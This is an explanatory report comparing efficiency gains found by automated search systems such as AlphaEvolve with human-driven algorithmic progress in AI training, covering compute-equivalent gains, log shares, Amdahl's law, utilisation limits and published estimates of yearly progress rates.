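# AI-found efficiency gains compared with human-driven algorithmic progress

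## What is being compared

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence means getting the same model performance from less training computation through better methods, with hardware held fixed. People made the best-known advances of this kind by thinking of a new network design or a better way to allocate training computation and then testing it. Automated search systems now produce some improvements too. A machine-found gain is an improvement whose specific design came from an automated search, whether or not a language model ran it. This definition includes searches without language models because programmers were already using machines to search for faster code in the 1980s.

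Comparing the two sources of progress takes a common unit, and the natural one is the computation that goes into training a model.

### What a training run uses up

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training runs the model over text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The usual measure of how well training went is loss, the model's average prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a one in eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and raising that chance to one in four would lower the loss to about 1.39.

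The work itself comes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Running a model over one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Training must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this roughly triples the bill. That gives the approximation which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use for the computation C of a run with N parameters and D tokens:

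C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as N and D grow. Ho and colleagues start from a formula of this shape:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can go below, the second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. A developer can lower the loss by buying more computation and raising N and D, or by using a better method, which achieves a lower loss with the same N and D. Ho and colleagues call one method twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the computation. Their measure covers pre-training, the long first phase of training on bulk text, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and prompting techniques.

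A FLOP count does not settle how long a run takes. Every chip has a peak arithmetic speed, and real workloads reach only a fraction of it, their utilisation. Roughly,

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation depends heavily on kernels, the low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. A kernel loads its inputs from a large, slow memory into a small, fast one, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. *FlashAttention*, by Dao, Fu and colleagues, gives figures for Nvidia's A100 chip. Its large memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, while its fast memory moves around 19 terabytes a second but holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processors. When an operation does little arithmetic per byte, memory traffic limits its speed, so a kernel that moves fewer bytes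 runs faster while returning the same answer.

A cluster scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre, works a level higher. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, it can't take more jobs, and the remaining processor capacity goes unused. A better placement rule recovers some of that capacity, so the same machines complete more jobs without any change to the models or their training.

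In the formula for time, a new model design usually changes the number of FLOP, a new kernel changes the utilisation, and a new scheduling rule changes how many chips are available. All three produce real savings, but a table of raw percentages would combine different quantities.

### Four human innovations

In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer. The transformer uses an operation called attention to relate all positions in a text to each other at once, instead of reading them one after another, so training can run in parallel across the whole sequence.

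Compute-optimal scaling is a rule for dividing a fixed budget between model size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, whereas developers had been enlarging their models and keeping the amount of data constant. (Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters against the 280 billion of an earlier model, Gopher, and four times the data. A quarter of N times four times D leaves 6ND where it was, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model.)

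Mixture-of-experts replaces a block of the network that every token would pass through with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four, or 3.125%. The model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

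FlashAttention is a kernel that computes exactly the same attention as before, but in blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory. The chip therefore doesn't have to write a very large intermediate table to slow memory and read it back.

The last two show how much FLOP and running time can diverge. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP but cut memory traffic from 35.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 35.1 to 11.7 milliseconds. By FLOP alone, it would count as a step backwards. For mixture-of-experts, a FLOP count can instead overstate the gain. The arithmetic per token depends on the few active experts, but the memory needed to store the weights and the work of updating them after each step grow in proportion to the total number of experts. In early runs by Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, adding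 experts reduced the number of tokens processed per second, although the useful work per token hardly changed. They rebuilt much of their training software to recover the speed.

### How an automated search works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a convenient example because its makers described it in some detail. According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person first supplies a complete starting program and an evaluation function. The starting program may be crude, and has marks around the parts that the system may change. The evaluation function is code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The system then repeats four steps.

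1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and writes them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change, usually as a set of passages to find and replace.
3. The system applies the change and runs the new program through the evaluation function.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score, where later rounds can draw on it.

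The version in the white paper used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones. The database favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety, since a search that only varied its current best program could get stuck on one idea.

Keeping good versions of a program and varying them makes a language model more useful than it would be making single suggestions, however good. Novikov and colleagues tested a variant that gave the model the same starting program every time, so that improvements could not accumulate, and it did worse on both of the mathematical tasks they tried. One of their programs for finding faster matrix multiplication methods needed 15 successive changes to reach its final form.

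Chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on many details of the chip. For example, AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the block size in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The evaluation function timed the kernel on Google's own chips. The engineers used half of the matrix shapes collected from real users for the search and held back the other half to test the rule on shapes it had not been tuned for. Candidates could change only how the multiplication was divided up, so none could make the result wrong.

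### Why the score has to be automatic and cheap

Language models propose many programs that do not work or that perform worse than the original. Running each program weeds these out, and no engineer could grade them all by hand. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve therefore cannot handle problems whose candidates need manual experiments. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that algorithm problems often suit this kind of search because a candidate is quick to check even when a good one is hard to find.

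The time and compute needed to check each proposal then limit how far the search can go. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics with a fixed time limit on each evaluation, so total evaluation time grew in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of proposals and needed each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on each. They also save time by testing every candidate on small, easy cases first and dropping the ones that fail.

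A hundred hours is ample for a kernel but far too little for a full training run. Tao and colleagues report 858 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip for their largest fully optimised configuration on recent Nvidia chips. They measured this rate on a different kind of model, so it serves here only for the order of magnitude. At that rate, the run of 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP described above would take about 136,000 chip-hours, more than a thousand times the allowance for one candidate. Scoring a thousand candidates that way would occupy ten thousand chips for about a year and a half.

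Nobody can test thousands of changes to a training method with a large training run for each, so a search over training methods has to use small runs and hope that the improvements hold at full size. Kernels don't have this problem, because the full-size operation takes a fraction of a second. Schedulers don't have it either. AlphaEvolve scored its data-centre scheduling rule in a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's workloads. Early machine-found gains are likely to cluster in areas like these, where testing a change takes little compute, whether or not the largest improvements are there.

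### Three questions

"Is AI discovery contributing to algorithmic progress?" combines three questions, and readers can easily mistake a figure for one as an answer to another.

- **Size:** how large is a single machine-found gain?
- **Yearly total:** what do all the machine-found gains of a year add up to?
- **Share:** what fraction of that year's algorithmic progress does the total make up?

The size of a gain depends on what it is measured against. AlphaEvolve's block-size rule made the kernels 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The 1% is the end-to-end gain, meaning the improvement in the whole training run, and only that figure can be counted toward a total.

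Efficiency gains multiply to give the yearly total. Ten gains of 1% each would total 10.5% (1.01^10 = 1.105), but only if they are separate and all apply to the same training run. If two companies each speed up the same multiplication, that counts as one gain for the field. A scheduling rule may save machines across a whole company, but most of those machines don't train models.

Working out what share of progress comes from AI-found gains requires a separate estimate of how fast methods are improving overall, which details about the search system can't provide. A 10.5% gain would be most of the progress in a year when methods improved by 15%, but a small part of it in a year when they improved threefold.

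In AlphaEvolve's case, people chose the problem, wrote the evaluation function and supplied the starting program. For some of the matrix problems, they improved the results further by building their own ideas into that program. The definition of a machine-found gain still credits the machine with the design, which is fairly generous. However, the definition excludes gains from human projects that used AI assistance, such as that of Tao and colleagues, who state that they used AI tools to help develop their code and kernels. It also doesn't count savings in engineering time. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from months to days. If that lets engineers try more of their own ideas, the benefit will appear as human innovations arriving sooner. AI's whole contribution to progress could therefore be larger than the machine-found share.

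People care about the share of algorithmic progress that comes from AI because of the claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made training more efficient for the language models it runs on. Taken literally, this is a feedback loop, because Gemini models propose changes that make Gemini cheaper to train, and Novikov and colleagues found that the search works better with better models. How much such a loop can accelerate progress depends on the share. Doubling a search system's productivity would raise the overall pace of algorithmic progress by about 1% if machine-found gains supply a hundredth of it, and by 50% if they supply half. The 1% saved on Gemini's training is compatible with either share.

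## Putting unlike gains on one scale

A new network design, a faster kernel and a better way of assigning jobs to chips save different things, but each saving has an equivalent in training computation. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's computation would have to increase to match the new method's result.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines an efficiency gain as g(C), where the old method reaches some level of performance with computation C and the new method reaches the same level with C/g(C). A method that needs 20% less computation has a gain of 1/0.8 = 1.25, not 1.20, so it is safest to convert percentages to factors first.

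The gain is a function of C because some methods help large runs more than small ones. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor E falls as A₁/C^a under the old method and as A₂/C^b under the new one. Setting the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/g gives

g(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/b) × C^((b − a)/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A single figure for a gain therefore holds only for a specific older method and amount of computation.

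### Shares and days

Because gains multiply, a gain of 2 and a gain of 3 should together make a gain of 6. (In practice a combination often comes to less than the product, because innovations interact.)

Dividing the factors by the total does not give sensible shares. 2 is a third of 6 and 3 is half of 6, which would leave a sixth of the progress without a cause. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6. The shares are then 39% and 61%, and they add up to the whole. This is the log share:

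log share = ln(gain) ÷ ln(total)

Dividing raw factors can cause a large error. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which the transformer and compute-optimal scaling together supply a factor of 1,309. Their log share is ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360 = 7.18 ÷ 8.12, or 88%, whereas dividing the raw factors gives 39%. The 39% figure is too low because only a factor of about 2.6 would remain without these two advances, so they must account for most of the progress.

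A share of a decade's progress is hard to picture when the gain is a percent or two. The time-equivalent is easier to grasp: it is how long the field would take to make the same gain at its usual rate. If methods improve by a constant factor every year, then

time-equivalent in days = 365 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Ho and colleagues expressed the transformer's gain both as a share of total progress and as years of progress. They took the gain as about 7-fold and the total over nine years as about 20,000-fold. On a log scale, that made the transformer roughly 20% of the total, or "nearly two years" of progress.

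In an invented example, a change makes a whole training run 5% more efficient in a field where methods improve threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses that yearly factor in its calculations, though published estimates are both higher and lower. The logarithm of 1.05 is 0.0488 and that of 3 is 1.0986, so the gain equals 365 × 0.0488 ÷ 1.0986, or about 16 days of progress at that rate. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

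| Gain | Log share of one year's progress | Time-equivalent at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.9% | 3.3 days |
| 1.05 | 4.4% | 16 days |
| 1.25 | 20% | 74 days |
| 2 | 63% | 230 days |
| 10 | 210% | 2.1 years |

A different yearly factor would scale every entry in the last two columns by the same proportion, so the order and relative sizes of the gains would not change.

### From one component to the whole run

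These formulas need the end-to-end gain, and engineers who speed up a kernel often report the speed of the kernel. To convert, let f be the fraction of the run time that the component took before the change and s the factor by which it became faster. The rest of the run takes as long as before, and the component now takes f/s, so

overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If a component takes 20% of the run time and someone makes it 1.25 times faster, the new run time is 0.8 + 0.2/1.25 = 0.96 of the old one. The overall gain is 1/0.96 = 1.042, or about 4%. When algorithmic progress is threefold a year, that gain equals 14 days of progress. Using the component's 1.25 instead of the overall 1.042 would give 74 days.

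Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. It limits how much speeding up a single component can speed up the whole run. In the example, the run would be only 1.25 times faster even if the component took no time at all. Repeated improvements to the same component also yield less each time. After the first speed-up, the component takes up a sixth of the run, so a second speed-up of the same size makes the run 3.4% faster, compared with 4.2% for the first.

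Dao and colleagues report that FlashAttention gave a speed-up of up to 7.6 times on the attention computation in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and a speed-up of 15% for the whole training of another model, BERT-large. The models and baselines differ (the BERT baseline was a speed record, set with software that experts had already tuned), so this pair should not be used to estimate f. But treating the 7.6 as an end-to-end gain would greatly overstate the benefit.

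The fraction f has to be a fraction of time rather than FLOP, because operations that mostly move data take up a larger share of the time than of the FLOP.

### Three channels

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, write the useful computation that a cluster can deliver as a product:

useful FLOP = peak speed × number of chips × time × utilisation × goodput

Goodput is the fraction of the allotted time that a run spends training, as opposed to saving its state, recovering from failures or waiting for data. Utilisation, as defined here, counts only the arithmetic that the model mathematically requires, so it excludes calculations that the software repeats to save memory. FlashAttention's extra arithmetic therefore doesn't count, and its shorter running time raises utilisation.

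Utilisation is the number of tokens processed per second, times the FLOP required per token, divided by the chip's peak FLOP per second (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026). For a model of 8 billion parameters, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives 57.9 billion FLOP per token and a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. At a hypothetical 17,000 tokens per second, each chip would do 984 trillion useful FLOP per second, a utilisation of 39%. The "GPU utilisation" shown on an ordinary monitoring screen is a different quantity, which can stay high while the processors wait for memory.

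An improvement can therefore reach a training run through three channels: fewer FLOP for a given loss, higher utilisation, or more usable chips, with fewer of them idle or waiting for the rest of their job's chips to come free. With the type and number of chips fixed, the three multiply:

total gain = FLOP gain × (new utilisation ÷ old) × (new usable fraction ÷ old)

The result is the gain in useful training for each chip-hour the developer pays for. Suppose that in one year a new method needs 20% fewer FLOP, better kernels raise utilisation from 40% to 42%, and a new scheduler raises the usable fraction of chip time from 95% to 96%. The total gain is 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.011, or about 1.33, with a time-equivalent of 94 days. On a log scale, the new method supplies 79% of the gain, the kernels 17% and the scheduler 4%.

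Google already uses a product of this type to manage its own machines. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) calculate the productivity of the company's fleet of TPUs, its in-house AI chips, by multiplying three fractions. The first is the fraction of chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs. The second is the fraction of that time in which the job makes progress that it saves. The third is the program's ideal running time, at the chip's theoretical peak, divided by its actual running time.

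Each fraction has to be measured after the change, because the channels affect one another. Wongpanich and colleagues describe a job that depends on an ordinary processor to feed it data. A faster program improves the last fraction, but the chips then wait longer for data, and overall productivity does not change.

New model designs can have a similar side effect. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of mixture-of-experts models and found that, at a fixed number of FLOP, a model with a smaller active part always did better, up to the edge of the range they had tested. But very sparse models run at low utilisation. When they fixed the hardware and time instead (four servers for five days), the best model was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the design that had won on FLOP. The models' ranking also differed between the two measures in full-scale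 test runs. When a FLOP gain comes with a fall in utilisation, it has to be multiplied by the ratio of new to old utilisation to give the gain in chip-hours.

### What FLOP-based estimates leave out

The best-known estimates of algorithmic progress cover only the first factor in the product. Ho and colleagues inferred each model's computation from 6ND and did not use running times or chip counts. A kernel that doubled the speed of every run in the data set would have left N, D and the loss unchanged, so the estimated rate of progress would have been the same. Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention among the innovations of the period, but their method does not count the time it saved. Gundlach and colleagues also count FLOP, and acknowledge that FlashAttention cuts time and energy without changing the count.

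FLOP-based estimates capture only some of the benefit of better kernels and schedulers, and only indirectly, whether people or AI found them. For example, faster attention makes it practical to train on longer passages of text, and Dao and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted text better when they did so. A lower loss for a given model would show up in the estimates. Developers can also use the time they save to train a bigger model or train on more data, but that raises N or D, so the gain looks like growth in computation, as if they had bought more chips.

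If FLOP efficiency triples each year, a 5% kernel gain is equivalent to 16 days of progress. This is a legitimate way to compare its size with that of the usual FLOP savings. Calling it 4.4% of the year's progress is slightly wrong, because that total leaves out the kernel gain itself. If FLOP efficiency tripled and utilisation rose by 5%, the total gain was 3.15-fold and the kernel's share was ln 1.05 ÷ ln 3.15, or 4.3%.

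The correction hardly matters for small gains. But if kernels doubled the speed of training in a year, it would lower their share of the total from 63% to 39%.

### The ceiling on utilisation

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so better use of the same chips can speed up a run at utilisation u by at most a factor of 1/u. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training. At exactly 40%, the largest possible gain is a factor of 2.5, which equals about ten months of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel efficiency of 50%, which leaves at most a factor of two, and contrast it with algorithms whose efficiency has improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving.

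Kernels alone are unlikely to achieve the full factor of 2.5, because faster arithmetic doesn't remove communication overhead or idle time. According to the guide, communication between chips adds 10 to 15% overhead on 64 chips. When developers split a model into four successive stages on different chips, idle time at the start and end of each batch adds another 15 to 25%.

Scheduling has its own ceiling, which in a well-run fleet may be very close. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google's TPU jobs, whatever their size, have all their chips available more than 95% of the time. Perfect scheduling could then add at most 1/0.95 = 1.053, or 17 days of progress. Google is probably better at this than most. On a cluster of 512 chips, according to the guide, placing a job on machines at random can make it two to three times slower through network congestion, so a badly managed cluster has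 much more to gain. (That loss would appear mainly as low utilisation, since the job does have its chips.)

The ceiling of 1/u holds only for a given chip and number format. Training has traditionally used 16 or 32 bits for each number, and recent chips can do 4-bit arithmetic much faster. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak and notes that utilisation measured this way can exceed 100%. Switching formats changes the peak, so the resulting speed-up doesn't count towards the 2.5-fold limit.

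A new generation of chips also moves the peak. Each generation has features that take substantial work to exploit, as Wongpanich and colleagues describe, so kernel engineers or an automated search must optimize again. A kernel tuned for one chip may be of little use on the next. FLOP savings from a better design usually carry over, so they can build up over decades, unlike savings from kernels.

### One-time gains and faster progress

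A 5% gain puts a developer 16 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Five years later it is still 16 days ahead, if nothing else has changed, because the gain raised efficiency once without changing its rate of improvement. If the developer instead found an additional 5% every year, its efficiency would grow by a factor of 3.15 a year rather than 3, and after five years the lead would be 81 days. The two cases look the same in a single year's figures, since both show a gain of 5%.

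Machine-found gains speed up progress only if they are additional to what engineers would have found anyway. If engineers were already getting 5% a year out of their kernels and an automated search took over and found the same 5%, the machine-found share would rise but the rate of progress would not change.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of training than others, which they think will probably produce "growth spurts". In their model, training has two parts whose costs add up, and AI improves only one. Progress speeds up at first, but as the improved part gets cheaper, the other comes to account for nearly all of the cost, and further improvement makes almost no difference. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole field. A spurt also ends if the improved part reaches its ceiling. They suggest that the boost should be larger where results are easy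 to check, as with kernels.

The formulas give a rough estimate of how long gains in utilisation could last. If an automated search raised utilisation by 25% every year, on top of threefold annual progress from other sources, the overall pace would be about 20% higher than before (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 3). Starting from 40%, utilisation would reach 100% in just over four years if the chip and number format stayed the same.

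## How fast algorithms have improved overall

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by calculating how much less computation a later model needed to match an earlier one's performance. They use models whose performance, training computation and release date they know or can estimate. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. Part of that spread is uncertainty, but much of it arises because researchers have estimated different quantities.

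### Following one level of performance

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and follow the cost of reaching it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt popular open-source models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, as Ho and colleagues recount. It had halved about every 16 months, which is a factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.7, a year. (Forty-four is about 5.5 halvings, so the whole fall took a little over seven years.)

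The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the target. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed that this method can give rates about ten times apart, depending on the test and the threshold. An easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because a somewhat larger version of an early model could have reached it. With a hard target, the early methods might need an almost unlimited amount of computation, so nearly all the progress appears to come from algorithms.

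The measured gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. Anson Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), compares the extra computation that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results with the computation that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results. Both are valid measures, but they are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose a new method needs 10 units of computation to match a 100-unit run of the old one, a tenfold gain. If the gain grows with scale, the old method might need 2,000 units to match a 100-unit run of the new one, a 20-fold gain.

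### The baseline for language models

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to many image models at once, so they didn't have to choose a target, and found a halving time of nine months. Ho and colleagues then did the same for language models released between 2012 and 2023. They gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and had all the data the formula required for about 231 of them: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the date, and the loss on one of three standard text datasets.

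They began with the usual formula for loss and let the date stand in for better methods. With t as the number of years since a reference date, they defined effective parameters and effective data as

N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

and put these into the formula in place of N and D:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

They left out the floor E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and including it made little difference to the halving time. If a and b were both zero, a model from 2022 would do no better than one from 2014 with the same parameters and data. If later models do better, the fitted values of a, b or both are positive.

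Training computation is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates, a and b, add. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference date. When N and D stay fixed, it grows at the rate a + b, so the computation needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

The halving time can be recalculated from the published coefficients. The exponents α and β are 0.068 and 0.040, and the corresponding yearly terms, α × a and β × b, are 0.004 and 0.036, so a is about 0.06 and b about 0.90. The halving time is then 0.693 ÷ (a + b) = 0.693 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, which people usually round to "3x a year". In other areas of computing, such as linear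 programming, better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling the available computation every one to two years, so progress in language modelling is relatively fast.

Ho and colleagues chose the formula behind the 8.4-month estimate from about 90 variants by repeatedly leaving a model out of the fit and predicting its result from the others. The ten best variants together gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also used a simpler method, tracking the computation needed to match a particular model's performance. This halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another language model of the period, which is equivalent to yearly reductions by factors of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7.

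The split between a and b is much less certain than their sum. Neither yearly term differs significantly from zero, because a fit that attributes more progress to better use of parameters attributes less to better use of data. Whitfill later found an error in the code that barely changed the numbers, and a calculation with updated data widened the interval for the yearly factor to between 1.5 and 64.

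Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. (This is 14.4 halvings, which take ten years at 8.4 months each, so the figure fits if both end years count in full.) Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same period. Effective compute therefore grew 22-billion-fold, and algorithms accounted for 42% of that growth on a log scale (ln 22,000 ÷ ln 22,000,000,000).

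The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warn that they saw no gain even half that size between any two models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, so they turned to scale-dependent gains to explain the rest. The yearly rate is more useful than the total. It also suits a comparison with machine-found gains because the data stop in 2023, two years before AlphaEvolve, and so cover a period when people made nearly all of the improvements. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that the pace changed within that period, although they could have missed a modest change.

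### Estimates from benchmark scores

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is a poor measure of long-run progress because the best models often get nearly everything right within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Many models had taken several of the same tests, so the 1,324 scores linked easy old benchmarks to hard new ones.

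To separate methods from computation, they assumed a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b (unrelated to the b in the loss formula) is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, because otherwise better methods in the larger models would inflate it. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from computation alone would require multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

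The estimate is extremely sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The yearly factor is 5 using the original Llama family alone, 4 using only Llama 2, and about 20 using only Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but could find no good reason to exclude it. Across the three families, with statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. A yearly factor of 1 would mean no progress, so this study on its own does little to narrow down the rate of progress.

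They also looked at the models that used their computation most efficiently (those with the highest b at each date) instead of the most capable ones. The central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. A company can build the most capable model partly by spending more, so its methods may not be the most efficient in use.

Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, gave a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His figure covers all of training, including post-training, which is the later work on a model. The 2024 formula leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. The clearest example is training models to reason at length before they answer. Ho's list of estimates includes a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from this on some science and mathematics tests.

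He does not derive the 10x from a calculation and says that he might give a different number on another day. His broader claim, that progress is "several times per year", has better support because several methods with different weaknesses give similar results. He adds an example that needs little modelling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training computation as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a general-knowledge benchmark, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

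Other guesses and estimates fall towards the lower end of his interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the rate at about 4x a year in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues give 3.5x for a statistical estimate of all of training by Whitfill and two co-authors. Ho's list gives the same estimate as 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

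### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) again tracks fixed targets, but uses many of them and covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of an index that combines several benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median slope was 16x a year. An average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement, was about 60x a year (1.76 powers of ten).

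Catch-up progress is a fall in the cost of something that a model can already do. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers who follow can copy known methods and train small models on the outputs of large ones. A 60-fold fall in the cost of matching last year's best model does not mean that this year's best model uses computation 60 times as efficiently.

The fixed-target method also gives noisy results when each line is based on only a handful of models. As an extreme case, Anson Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If computation fell fivefold every month, the yearly factor would be 5^12, or about 244 million. In the discussion of MIRI's post, a critic called the estimates too high, partly because later developers are more likely to tune their models to well-known tests. The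 author accepted this limitation but defended counting gains from reasoning training because it is an improvement in method like any other.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agreed in his comments that 3x is too low for catch-up progress. MIRI's post has 60x in its title, but its author expects about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

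Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in one data set of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training computation, release period and developer, and the remainder to the individual model. The effect of release period represents the progress that all developers shared, which between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in training computation.

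The midpoints of those periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the yearly factor is 7.5^(12/19.5), or about 3.5. On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold, or 4.4x a year. These conversions are approximate because releases were not spread evenly within each period. Both rates are close to the older baseline, although the data, test and method were all different.

At the frontier, this shared progress mattered less than increases in training computation. Training computation for the best model in the data rose nearly 5,000-fold, from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On a log scale, the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress is 19% of the combined gain (ln 7.5 ÷ ln 37,500). Mertens and colleagues reach a similar result with their full model, in which computation explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

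Their starting point probably exaggerates the role of computation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within their first period, and was more capable than any Llama model of the time, so the frontier already used more computation than their data suggest. If computation grew less from that higher starting point, algorithms would account for a larger share of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data account for 0.297 of that, or roughly half.

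The same data set gives a very different result for a fixed score. The computation that major developers needed to reach 15% on the test (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold in the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, or about 6x a year. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold, or roughly 60x a year. The second figure has the same weakness as any record low, because a single unusually efficient or well-tuned small model can set it.

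### Progress as a remainder

All these studies estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computation and attribute the rest to algorithms. If they underestimate the effect of computation, their estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too high.

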